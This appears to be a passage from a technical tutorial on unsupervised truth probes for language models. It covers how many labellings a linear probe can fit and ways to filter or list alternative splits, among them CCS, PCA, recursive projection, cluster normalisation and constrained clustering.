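Replacing each probability $p$ with $1-p$ can change the original confidence term, because that term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version, $\min\{p^+,\,p^-,\,1-p^+,\,1-p^-\}^2$, which stays the same because the replacement only reorders the four numbers. The averaged prediction $\tilde p$ becomes $1-\tilde p$, so the answer flips unless $\tilde p$ was exactly 0.5.

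For the cat pair, the half-trained probe gave probabilities of 0.924 and 0.182. The replacement turns them into 0.076 and 0.818. Their sum moves from 1.106 to 0.894, which is equally far from 1, and the smallest value among the two probabilities and their complements is still 0.076. The symmetric loss therefore stays at 0.017, but the averaged prediction falls from 0.87 to 0.13, so the new probe classifies the claim that cats are mammals as false.

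Both proofs assume that a probe can assign any probabilities to any question. A linear probe has to compute its probabilities from the activations, using the same weights for every question. If two questions had identical activations, no probe could give them different answers. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems don't show that a real probe can express a given labelling, or that training would find it.

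### How many labellings a linear probe can produce

CCS answers "yes" when $\theta^{\top}d>0$, where $d$ is the contrast difference. The probe therefore draws a flat boundary through the origin and labels the questions by the side they fall on. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of labellings that such boundaries can produce. If there are $p$ points in $n$ dimensions, and no $n$ of them are linearly dependent, the number is

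$$C(p,n)=2\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take any labelling that a boundary can produce for the existing $p$ points. If such a boundary can also pass through the new point, tilting it slightly one way or the other gives the new point either label. Otherwise the new point's label is forced. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p,n-1)$ labellings for which this is possible, and

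$$C(p+1,n)=C(p,n)+C(p,n-1)$$

A single question has two labellings. In two dimensions, each further question adds two, so $q$ questions have $2q$ labellings. In three dimensions, adding a question to $q$ existing ones adds $2q$ labellings, so ten questions have $2+(2+4+\dots+18)=92$. The probe can therefore produce about 9% of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ conceivable labellings. If the boundary did not have to pass through the origin, the formula would use one more dimension, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains, and the count would rise to 260.

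The restriction disappears when there are more dimensions than questions. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions and activations of 4,096 numbers, a common size. Normalisation makes the contrast differences sum to zero, so they are not linearly independent. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's count to dependent points. If the points span $r$ dimensions and every $r$ of them are linearly independent, Cover's formula holds with $r$ in place of $n$. When the zero sum is the only dependence, $r$ is 999 and the count is $2^{1000}-2$, or about $10^{301}$.

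The two missing labellings are "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. They are impossible because the scores $\theta^{\top}d$ sum to zero and so can't all have the same sign. For any other labelling with $k$ "yes" questions, we can give each "yes" question a score of $1/k$ and each "no" question a score of $-1/(1000-k)$. These scores sum to zero, which is the only constraint, so some set of weights produces them.

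The argument extends to the full CCS loss. Suppose the only linear dependences among the 2,000 normalised activations are that the "Yes" activations sum to zero and so do the "No" activations. Then some weights give each "Yes" statement the score above and the matching "No" statement the negative of that score. With $b=0$ the two probabilities add up to 1, and scaling up the weights brings the confidence term arbitrarily close to zero. A linear probe can therefore approach the lookup table's loss of zero for every labelling except the two constant ones.

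With more questions, requiring opposite answers within each pair does rule out some labellings. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, count the labellings available when the points come in pairs that must share a label. Contrast pairs take this form if we reverse the sign of every "No" activation. On average over randomly oriented pairs, a linear probe can produce half of all labellings when the ratio of questions to dimensions is about

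$$\frac{2}{3-2\Psi},\qquad \Psi=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the members of a pair after the sign reversal. In 4,096 dimensions this gives 8,192 questions if the original activations are exact opposites ($\rho=1$) and 4,096 if they are unrelated ($\rho=0$). Data sets for belief probes are often smaller than either.

Nearly all of the $10^{301}$ labellings are arbitrary, so these counts don't measure how many truth-like features a model has. Burns hypothesises that there are few. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. The counts show that a low training loss is not evidence for either view when there are more dimensions than questions.

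### Filters and what they cost

Reducing the number of dimensions shortens the list the most. A researcher can project the contrast differences onto their first few principal components and allow only splits that a linear probe can make there. Cover's formula then applies with the smaller dimension (*Statistical learning theory of structured data*, 2020). The table gives the number of splits of 1,000 questions. Each count is half the number of labellings, because swapping the true and false labels leaves the split unchanged.

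| Dimensions kept | Possible splits | Chance that a new question is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 499,501 | 0.2% |
| 10 | $3\times10^{21}$ | 1% |
| 100 | $7\times10^{138}$ | 11% |
| 999 | $5\times10^{300}$ | nearly 100% |

The last column follows from another of Cover's results. A new question is ambiguous if two boundaries can split the existing questions identically but label the new one differently. For a randomly chosen split, the probability of ambiguity is $C(p,n-1)/C(p,n)$. In 999 dimensions, how a probe splits 1,000 questions gives almost no information about how it would label the next one.

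This filter discards truth if truth lies outside the components kept. Schouten and Bloem report how accurately each of the first five components classifies statements for nine data sets and two token positions in Llama 2. The first component was the most accurate, or tied, in 11 of the 18 cases, and the second in five. The other two needed the fourth and fifth components. Keeping the first two components would have been enough in most cases, but the researchers needed labels to find that out.

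A researcher can also require a low loss on questions held out from training. A probe that always returns 0.4 has a loss of $0.4^2+(0.8-1)^2=0.2$, the lowest for any constant, so a probe with a held-out loss above 0.2 does worse than one that ignores its input. Holding questions out is useful even when a method uses no labels and could therefore train on the questions of interest. If almost every split can fit the training questions, a researcher can tell only from new questions whether a probe's consistency was an accident of fitting.

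The 0.2 threshold can reject accurate probes. In an early replication of CCS, some probes with held-out losses above 0.2 still classified most statements correctly. For example, if a probe gives the two statements probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, its consistency term alone is 0.30, which exceeds the threshold, but its averaged prediction is 0.675, so it answers "yes". Prominent features also pass the threshold more easily unless each probe is scaled to its own best length. In the four-group example, a probe of length 0.4 passes along Alice's direction, with a loss of 0.13, but fails along the truth direction, with a loss of 0.203.

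Schouten and Bloem offer a measure of consistency that avoids the problem of scale. If $X$ and $Y$ are the positions of the two normalised activations along a direction, they compare the variance of the sum with the variance of the activations themselves:

$$\frac{E[(X+Y)^2]}{E[X^2]+E[Y^2]}$$

The ratio is 0 when the two activations are always opposite, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are equal. Doubling the activations doesn't change it, so a direction along which they barely vary no longer looks consistent merely because $X+Y$ is small. The ratio is informative only with enough questions, because with 1,000 questions in 4,096 dimensions some direction will have a ratio of 0 for almost any labelling.

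They also plotted the scores of the ten most consistent directions, using differences in variance instead of ratios. One direction stood out for Amazon reviews and two for COPA. The scores were more evenly spread for SNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another. CCS's accuracy on SNLI had a standard deviation of 14 points across 30 random starts, compared with less than one point on Amazon reviews. An even spread is therefore a sign that several splits may be competing.

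Another filter keeps only the splits with a clear gap between their two groups. A model that represents each statement as clearly true or false should produce two clusters along the truth direction, with few points in between. Suppose the points in the four-group example scatter around their centres with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. The two sides are then 12 standard deviations apart along Alice's direction, 4 along the truth direction and 2 along the direction for whether Alice is right. Two equal bell-shaped groups merge into a single hump when they are 2 standard deviations apart, so the filter removes the split on whether Alice is right and keeps truth. If the scatter were twice as large, the true and false groups would also be only 2 standard deviations apart, and the filter would remove truth too.

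A gap filter is also likely to fail on hard questions, where the model may be unsure. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted Chinchilla's contrast differences for questions about common misconceptions, they saw no clusters for true and false with their default prompt. When there are more dimensions than questions, a gap can easily appear by accident. The scores of $1/k$ and $-1/(1000-k)$ put every "yes" question at one point and every "no" question at another, which leaves a perfect gap for any labelling. So this filter, too, should use held-out questions.

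Finally, a researcher can test whether a split is stable by drawing random halves of the questions, repeating the search on each half, and applying the resulting probes to the full set. A split that reappears is less likely to be an accident of the sample. Repeating CCS with new random starts, by contrast, varies the optimisation but not the data. There seems to be no published test of resampling on belief probes.

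The stability test takes extra computing, and it can also reject truth when another feature is equally prominent. PCA can't separate two directions with equal variance, so it returns a mixture of them that changes from sample to sample. Passing the test is weak evidence that a direction tracks truth, since PCA would return Alice's opinion from nearly every sample.

### When two probes give the same split

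Even in three dimensions, 1,000 questions have almost half a million splits, but many of these differ on only a few questions. Whether two probes count as the same candidate depends on their answers, not on the angle between their directions. If a model stored truth in two separate coordinates, a probe reading one would be at right angles to a probe reading the other, but both would give the same split. In the four-group example, the directions (0.32, 0.95, 0) and (0.31, 0.95, 0) are less than one degree apart, but the first splits the questions by Alice's answer and the second by truth.

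Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, treat two classifiers as equivalent if they give the same answers on a chosen set of unlabelled examples. We also have to ignore a split's polarity because, as Lee and colleagues note, a probe and its exact opposite rely on the same features even though they disagree on every question. Probes trained on noisy data will rarely match exactly, so a researcher needs to measure how close two splits are.

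The agreement rate is the share of questions on which two probes give the same answer. If it is below 50%, we reverse one probe's answers. The measure is easy to understand but misleading when the probes split the questions into unequal groups. Two unrelated probes that each answer "yes" to 90% of questions will agree on 82% of them by chance.

The Rand index considers pairs of questions. It is the share of pairs that the two splits treat alike, either by placing both questions in the same group or by separating them. Polarity doesn't matter, because reversing a split changes neither outcome. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the value expected by chance:

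$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\text{RI}-E[\text{RI}]}{1-E[\text{RI}]}$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical splits and averages 0 for unrelated ones, if the correction for chance suits the data. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) compares several versions of this correction. The usual one keeps the group sizes fixed. Another assumes that all ways of dividing the data into the same number of groups are equally likely, which makes the expected Rand index about 0.5 for two groups. If two unrelated splits both put 90% of the questions on one side, their Rand index is about 0.70, which becomes 0 under the usual correction but 0.41 under the other.

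Mutual information measures how much one split tells us about the other. If $u$ and $v$ are the two probes' answers, it is

$$I(u;v)=\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)P(v)}$$

Mutual information ranges from 0 bits for unrelated splits to 1 bit for identical splits into equal halves, and it also ignores polarity. For large sets divided into equal halves, an agreement rate of $r$ gives an ARI of about $(2r-1)^2$, and the three measures compare as follows.

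| Agreement rate | Adjusted Rand index | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or 0% | 1 | 1 bit |
| 90% or 10% | 0.64 | 0.53 bits |
| 75% or 25% | 0.25 | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 0 bits |

*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends the adjusted Rand index (ARI) when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and chance-adjusted mutual information when they are unbalanced and some are small. Researchers usually balance belief-probe data sets, so the ARI suits most of them.

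None of these measures gives a cut-off for treating two splits as duplicates. Two probes that each read the same feature with 90% accuracy, and make unrelated errors, agree on 82% of questions. But if Alice were right 82% of the time, her answers would match the true ones just as often, and merging the two splits would lose one of them. Before removing duplicates, a researcher could measure how well repeated runs of one method agree, and examine the questions on which two candidates differ.

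### Ranking the seven splits of the four-group example

The four-group example has few enough splits to list them all. A common measure of a split's quality is the between-group variance, which is the average squared distance from the centre of a question's group to the centre of the whole data set. It equals the total variance, 10.25, minus the quantity k-means minimises.

If we split by Alice's answer, the group centres are (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0), so the between-group variance is 9. Splitting by truth puts them at (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which gives 1. If we separate the questions where both Alice and the true answer say "yes" from the rest, the smaller group's centre is (3, 1, 0.5), at a squared distance of 10.25, and the larger group's centre is a third as far away on the other side. The between-group variance is then

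$$\tfrac14\times10.25+\tfrac34\times\tfrac{10.25}{9}=3.42$$

The other three ways to separate one group give the same value by symmetry.

| Split | Share of questions on each side | Between-group variance | Widest gap along any direction | Possible in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's answer | 50/50 | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| One group against three (four splits) | 25/75 | 3.42 | 2.1 | No |
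| True answer | 50/50 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Whether Alice is right | 50/50 | 0.25 | 1 | No |

Ranking by quality alone puts truth sixth, as k-means did. Alice's split comes first, and the next four don't correspond to any single feature. Those four score well because each captures a third of the variance in every coordinate, and a third of the variance in Alice's coordinate is already 3. Each matches the true answers on 75% of questions, so an inspector could mistake one for a noisy version of truth.

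Neither consistency nor the gap identifies truth here, and the gap is slightly wider for the one-against-three splits than for truth. Requiring the two sides of a split to be equal in size removes those four splits and moves truth up to second place. This requirement is reasonable when each question offers two options in random order, as in Farquhar and colleagues' topic questions, because the right answer then comes first about half the time. It could exclude truth on naturally occurring yes/no questions.

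Keeping only the first two principal components works better still. The four groups then lie at the corners of a rectangle centred on the origin, so a boundary through the origin can split them only by Alice's answer or by truth. Keeping one component would leave only the split by Alice's answer.

The list grows quickly with the number of features. Three independent yes/no features divide the questions into eight groups, and there are 127 ways to split those groups in two. Four features give 16 groups and 32,767 ways. If the groups are the same size, requiring equal sides reduces these numbers to 35 and 6,435, which are still far larger than the number of features.

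## Listing splits by removing directions already found

A researcher can build a list of splits one at a time by finding a split, removing its direction from the activations, and searching again in what remains. Choosing how much to remove is difficult, because the next search can return the same split along a new direction if the researcher removes too little, and removing too much makes truth harder to read from the activations.

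### Removing one direction

Suppose the first search returns a direction $w$ of length 1. Projection, the standard way to remove it, replaces each contrast difference $d$ with

$$d'=d-(w^{\top}d)\,w$$

Here $w^{\top}d$ is the question's position along $w$. Subtracting $(w^{\top}d)\,w$ from $d$ sets this position to zero for every question and leaves the components perpendicular to $w$ unchanged. If $w$ is Alice's axis, $(1,0,0)$, the difference $(3, 1, 0.5)$ becomes $(0, 1, 0.5)$.

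In the four-group example, k-means and PCA both return Alice's split first. The table shows the between-group variance of all seven splits as the procedure continues.

| Split | At the start | Without Alice's axis | Also without the truth axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's answer | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| One group against three (four splits) | 3.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| True answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether Alice is right | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

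Truth moves from sixth place to first after one removal. Without Alice's coordinate, the one-against-three splits rank below truth, and they never reach first place. Three rounds therefore return the three features and skip the other four splits. Each round removes one dimension, so the list can't be longer than the number of dimensions.

### Successive principal components

With PCA as the search method, this procedure returns the principal components in order, and a single calculation gives all of them. The covariance between the scores along two directions $u$ and $w$ is $u^{\top}\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. If $w$ is a principal component, $\Sigma w$ is a multiple of $w$, so the covariance is zero whenever $u$ and $w$ are at right angles. Removing a principal component therefore leaves only scores that are uncorrelated with it. Removing most other directions doesn't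 guarantee this, and two probes at right angles can give strongly correlated scores.

A principal component doesn't always contain a whole feature. On SNLI, Schouten and Bloem found that the first and third components each classified 77% of statements correctly, while the best of their 30 CCS probes reached 90%. PCA had probably divided truth between the two components. If so, a list of components would contain two noisy versions of truth and no good one.

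Their own method, which ranks directions by consistency, also produces a list of orthogonal directions at once. They tried it on four versions of statements about cities, naming the right or wrong country with or without a negation. In Llama 2, the first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they named the right country, regardless of negation, and the third separated negated statements from the rest.

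Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a different order in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. He computed the first component of the differences between true and false statements, mixing affirmative and negated pairs. It had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with a direction along which true and false swap sides when the statement is negated, and only 0.157 with the direction that tracks truth in both kinds of statement. When he used labels to locate the truth-tracking direction, it separated true from false negated statements with an AUROC of 0.954. If the affirmative and negated differences were equally long, the two directions would be at right angles and the truth-tracking one would come second on the list.

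Truth could also be much further down the list. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a truth direction found with labels accounted for 1.01% and 0.67% of the variance in a model's activations on two tasks, compared with 33% and 36% for the highest-variance direction at right angles to it. On the first task, up to 65 more directions could each account for more variance than the truth direction. The list would probably be shorter for contrast differences, but a researcher without labels can't tell when it is safe to stop.

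### Orthogonal clustering

Statisticians use the same procedure to find several groupings of one data set. *Iterative Spectral Method for Alternative Clustering* (Wu, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a family of iterative methods that start from a known grouping and look for a different good one. *Non-Redundant Multi-View Clustering Via Orthogonalization* (Cui, Fern and Dy, 2007) presents one of the earliest, which reduces the data with PCA, clusters it with k-means, removes what the clusters capture, and repeats. It stops after a chosen number of rounds or when almost no variation remains.

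They propose two variants, which remove different things. Orthogonal clustering removes from each point $x$ the direction of its own cluster's centre $\mu_j$:

$$x'=\left(I-\frac{\mu_j\mu_j^{\top}}{\mu_j^{\top}\mu_j}\right)x$$

Points in different clusters can therefore lose different directions. The other variant, clustering in orthogonal subspaces, removes the same directions from every point. It applies PCA to the $k$ cluster centres, puts the first $k-1$ components into a matrix $A$, and computes

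$$x'=\bigl(I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}\bigr)x$$

For a true/false split there are only two clusters, and both variants remove the same direction, the difference between the two cluster centres. Both begin by centring the data, so the two centres, weighted by cluster size, add up to zero. The centres therefore lie on a single line through the origin, and this line is the direction that both variants remove.

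One of their tests closely resembles the four-group example. They generated four clusters of 125 points in two dimensions and asked for two groups. The first two rounds paired the clusters in two different ways, leaving nothing for a third round.

In tests on real data, the first round grouped 624 photographs of 20 people mostly by person, and the second grouped them by pose. With 1,041 university web pages, the first round roughly followed the type of page, such as course or student pages, and the second loosely followed the university. The largest cluster for each university held 35% to 54% of that university's pages, compared with 25% if they had been spread evenly over the four clusters.

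The researchers used their knowledge of the data to choose the number of clusters. For the photographs, they asked for 20 in the first round, because they hoped to find the 20 people, and four in the second. Belief probes always use two groups, so they don't require this choice, but the number of rounds is still unknown. There seems to be no published test of orthogonal clustering on a language model's contrast differences.

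### Null-space projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) use repeated projection for a different purpose, erasing a property such as gender from word vectors. Their method, iterative null-space projection, requires labels. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects the vectors onto the space at right angles to the classifier's direction, and trains another classifier on the result. It repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. They prove that the successive directions are at right angles to each other.

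Removing directions can leave nonlinear information behind. A linear classifier initially told male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. Wu and colleagues raise the same limitation for orthogonal clustering, which removes only linear dependence on the earlier grouping.

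Null-space projection uses the same labels in every round, but it can find many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions carry information about gender. A new direction orthogonal to the earlier ones is therefore poor evidence of a new feature.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain why the original method needs so many rounds. Its classifier is a support vector machine, which places its boundary according to the nearest points and ignores most of the others, so removing its direction leaves much of the difference between the groups in place. When they removed the difference of the group means instead, one projection was as effective as 10 to 15 of the original ones. Adding random projections after theirs reproduced the other effects of the extra rounds on the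 word vectors, so those later rounds may have had little to do with gender. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives an example where null-space projection isn't optimal even for linear regression.

A few outliers can pull the mean away from most of the points, and the groups may then remain separable after the projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues offer a version based on a high-dimensional median. It has better guarantees, but computing it exactly takes a lot of computation when there are many dimensions.

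### Recursive CCS

Recursive CCS applies repeated projection to belief probes. It trains a CCS probe, then trains another whose direction must be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. Nora Belrose suggested the idea, and an early replication of CCS tested it on UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict the next token. The replication used only data sets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

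Ordinary CCS was fairly stable in these conditions. Probes trained from different seeds on the same data often had cosine similarities of 0.4 or more, compared with typically about 0.03 for random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions. A single probe trained on all the data sets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each. Both results suggest that CCS was finding one particular direction.

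Recursive CCS found 20 mutually orthogonal probes with similar accuracy on most data sets. On UnifiedQA, with all the data sets combined, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% after the first removal, and the average declined only slightly over the 20 rounds. On GPT-J it declined somewhat more. Even random directions averaged 75% on some of the easier data sets when each was scored with whichever polarity was more accurate, so accurate directions are less rare than one might expect.

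The replication's author concluded that the models had many truth-like features and that choosing among them would take more information than the one to three bits Burns had imagined. Choosing one of 20 probes would take about five bits. But combinations of the probes are often good probes too. Since each probe can be included or left out, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, and choosing one would take 20 bits.

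A further experiment projected out the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, which reduced the accuracy of both CCS probes and probes trained on labels to about 50%. A single direction therefore contained all the truth information these probes could use, even though removing a CCS probe's own direction had almost no effect.

### Whether the probes give different splits

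Burns replied that the number of different splits matters, not the number of directions the probes use. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many boundaries can pass between them. The 20 probes might then all produce roughly the same split, and choosing among them would take no extra bits.

A commenter showed how redundant coordinates produce this situation. Suppose a model stores truth in 20 coordinates, each equal to $t$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. Reading any one coordinate gives 92% accuracy, and the 20 axes are at right angles, so recursive CCS could list all of them. Their average is almost perfectly accurate because the noise mostly cancels. Removing its direction, (1, 1, …, 1), leaves only noise, and accuracy falls to 50%. One feature can therefore explain both results of the replication. The CCS loss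 doesn't penalise a probe for using only part of the available information, so CCS won't necessarily find the average.

The reported accuracies also limit how different the splits can be. Probes with 92% and 91% accuracy are wrong on 8% and 9% of questions, so they disagree on at most 17%. Neither could be tracking the opinions of someone who is right half the time, but one could be tracking those of a well-informed person, because the replication didn't test the probes on questions that people get wrong.

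Burns took the difference-of-means experiment as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. Commenters objected that the result mostly follows from algebra. If half the statements are true, half the difference between the two means equals the covariance between the activations and the labels. Once that direction is removed, every remaining linear score is uncorrelated with the labels, whether the model had one truth-like feature or several. One commenter generated data with two coordinates that independently predicted the label, removed the difference of means, and found that no linear classifier did well afterwards. Burns's experiment therefore doesn't settle how many features the model had.

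A better test would compare the probes' answers, using one of the agreement measures for splits, or compare their scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight the cosine similarity between two probes by the covariance of the activations:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

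The weighted cosine similarity between two probes is the correlation between their scores. For two of the 20 redundant coordinates, it is 0.67, while the ordinary cosine similarity is 0. Ying and colleagues used labels to train probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for several kinds of true and false statements, then tested each probe on the others' data. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity.

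They also used null-space projection to look for several truth directions. They trained on labels from all the data sets at once and found five orthogonal directions that were accurate on every kind of statement. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test involving insider trading. After removing these and other directions that several kinds of statement shared, they found directions that were accurate on one kind and near chance on the rest. So a large model can have both near-duplicates of a general truth direction and directions that are useful only for particular topics. Sorting them into these types required labels, which recursive CCS doesn't use.

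Burns suggested another experiment, sorting the statements by a CCS probe's answers and taking the difference between the two groups' means. Removing that direction instead of the probe's own would be the two-cluster version of Cui and colleagues' method. If all 20 probes gave the same split, the next search after that removal should return a different feature. There seems to be no published result for this version of recursive CCS.

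### When the other feature is correlated with truth

Removing the difference of means prevents many duplicates, but it can also remove part of the truth signal. This doesn't happen in the four-group example, because Alice is right half the time. Suppose instead that she is right on 80% of questions, and that we keep only the first two coordinates, $(3a,\,t)$, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each.

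When Alice answers "Yes", the average of $t$ is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, so the mean of that group is (3, 0.6). The mean of the other group is (−3, −0.6). The line between them tilts towards truth, and only the direction at right angles to it, proportional to (−0.2, 1), survives the projection. Without noise, a question's position along that direction is

$$\frac{t-0.6\,a}{\sqrt{1.04}}$$

If Alice is right, the question is 0.39 from the boundary, on the correct side. If she is wrong, it is 1.57 away, also on the correct side. Noise then causes errors on 21.6% of the questions Alice gets right and 0.1% of those she gets wrong, for a total of

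$$0.8\times21.6\%+0.2\times0.1\%\approx17\%$$

Before the removal, a probe reading the truth coordinate was wrong on only 2.3% of questions. The result depends on which direction the researcher removes.

| Direction removed | Proportional to | Error on truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's own axis | (1, 0) | 2.3% |
| Best linear discriminant for Alice's answer | (1, 0.06) | 4% |
| Difference of Alice's group means | (1, 0.2) | 17% |
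| First principal component | (1, 0.21) | 19% |

An unsupervised search doesn't have access to Alice's exact axis. Removing the linear discriminant, which accounts for the spread within each group, does less damage than removing the difference of means, but it leaves more of the correlation with Alice's answer. Removing the difference of means still leaves some correlation, since the remaining split matches her answer on 63% of questions.

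The damage grows as Alice becomes more accurate. If she is right on 90% of questions, removing the difference of means raises the error on truth to 31%. This is a serious problem for belief probes because the features researchers most want to separate from truth, such as what a well-informed person would say, are highly correlated with it. A similar loss occurs if the model stores two unrelated features along directions that aren't at right angles. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, removing one direction reduces the separation along the other by 13%.

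### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues propose handling distracting features with cluster normalisation, which doesn't project out any directions. It first averages the two activations of each contrast pair. Truth and the answer word change sign between the two, so they should cancel, leaving shared features such as the added word or Alice's verdict. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, which doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, then groups these averages. Within each cluster, the method normalises the activations of the two answers separately, as CCS normally does for the whole data set. The researchers then train CCS or PCA on the normalised activations.

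This removes the coordinate that combines the answer word with "Banana" or "Shed", which ordinary normalisation does not remove. Within the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" statement has the value +1 on this coordinate and every "negative" one has −1, so subtracting each group's average sets the coordinate to zero.

The results on Mistral-7B were as follows.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
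|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Added words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

With the added words, the method closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the unsupervised probes and the labelled one. With Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but made almost no difference to PCA. It also made almost no difference on a set of common misconceptions without planted features, where accuracy still depended on the wording of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues say that the method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from its simulation of somebody else's. Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation and report that highly salient features reduced the accuracy of all their methods.

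In the correlated example, cluster normalisation can avoid the damage that projection causes, because it doesn't require the new direction to be at right angles to the removed one. Suppose Alice's verdict also shows up in the pair averages, so the clusters match her answers. Subtracting (3, 0.6) from the contrast differences in one cluster and (−3, −0.6) in the other leaves only noise in Alice's coordinate. If we skip the rescaling step, PCA then returns the direction (0, 1). Laurito and colleagues apply their trained probes to test data with ordinary normalisation, where this direction separates true from false with the original 2.3% error.

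The method depends on the pair averages containing no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation. If a model computed the answer to a question before reading the final word, the activations for both members of the pair could contain that answer. The clusters might then separate questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No", and normalising within them would remove the information about truth.

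Cluster normalisation also removes distracting features without listing them. To build a list, a researcher could replace the clusters with the two groups from the last split, subtract each group's average contrast difference from its members, and search again. In the correlated example, this would also return (0, 1). There seems to be no published test of this variant on language models, and it would work less well for splits without a clear gap. If the scores along a direction follow a bell curve, splitting them at zero and subtracting the two averages leaves 36% of the variance, which may be enough for the next search to return the same direction.

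## Listing splits by penalising agreement with earlier ones

An alternative to projection is to let the next probe use any direction, but lower its score if its answers agree with a split already on the list. Projection forces the next search to use a new direction, which doesn't guarantee a new grouping of the questions. In the example with 20 noisy truth coordinates, two probes that read different coordinates agree on 86% of questions. Projection can also rule out the direction that reads truth best, as it does when Alice is right on 80% of questions.

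### Constrained clustering and COALA

Constrained clustering gives an algorithm extra information about pairs of points. A must-link constraint requires two points to share a group, and a cannot-link constraint requires them to be in different ones. The consistency rule in CCS is in effect a cannot-link constraint on the two members of each contrast pair. To find an alternative to a known grouping, a researcher can add a cannot-link constraint for every pair of points that the known grouping puts together.

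Correa Guerrero (2014) points out in *Alternative Blockmodelling* that an algorithm can't satisfy all of these constraints if the number of groups is fixed. With two groups, the constraints conflict as soon as Alice gives the same answer to three questions, because two of them must share a group. If she says "Yes" to half of 1,000 questions and "No" to the rest, there are 249,500 constraints, and no split satisfies more than 125,000. A split reaches that maximum by dividing both her "Yes" questions and her "No" questions in half, which makes it unrelated to her answers. Must-link constraints work even worse here, because requiring every two questions that Alice answers differently to share a group would put all 1,000 in one group.

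Bae and Bailey (2006), in *COALA*, treat the constraints as preferences. Their algorithm starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters, measuring the distance between clusters as the average distance between their members. At each step it finds two candidate mergers. One joins the closest pair of clusters overall, at distance $d_q$, and the other joins the closest pair that breaks no constraint, at distance $d_o$. COALA chooses the merger that respects the constraints if

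$$\frac{d_q}{d_o}\ge\omega$$

and otherwise merges the closest pair. The ratio is at most 1, so a threshold $\omega$ near 0 favours a different grouping and a threshold near 1 favours tight clusters. Once no merger respects the constraints, the algorithm always merges the closest pair. (The paper's pseudocode has the two branches the wrong way round, so anyone implementing COALA should follow the text.)

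Suppose the questions in the four-group example have no noise, and COALA receives Alice's split as the known grouping. It first merges questions with identical contrast differences, which are at distance zero, and this gives the four groups. The closest groups are those with the same answer from Alice, at a distance of 2.24. The closest groups that respect the constraints are those with the same true answer, at a distance of 6.08. The ratio of the first distance to the second is 0.37, so COALA returns the true/false split if $\omega$ is below 0.37. With the default value of 0.6, it returns Alice's split again.

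The threshold can also be too low. A cluster that contains questions from both of Alice's groups conflicts with every other question, so each cluster can take part in only one merger that respects the constraints. In noisy data, a very low threshold would use up these mergers early, on single questions that happen to be close, while a moderate threshold delays them until whole groups have formed.

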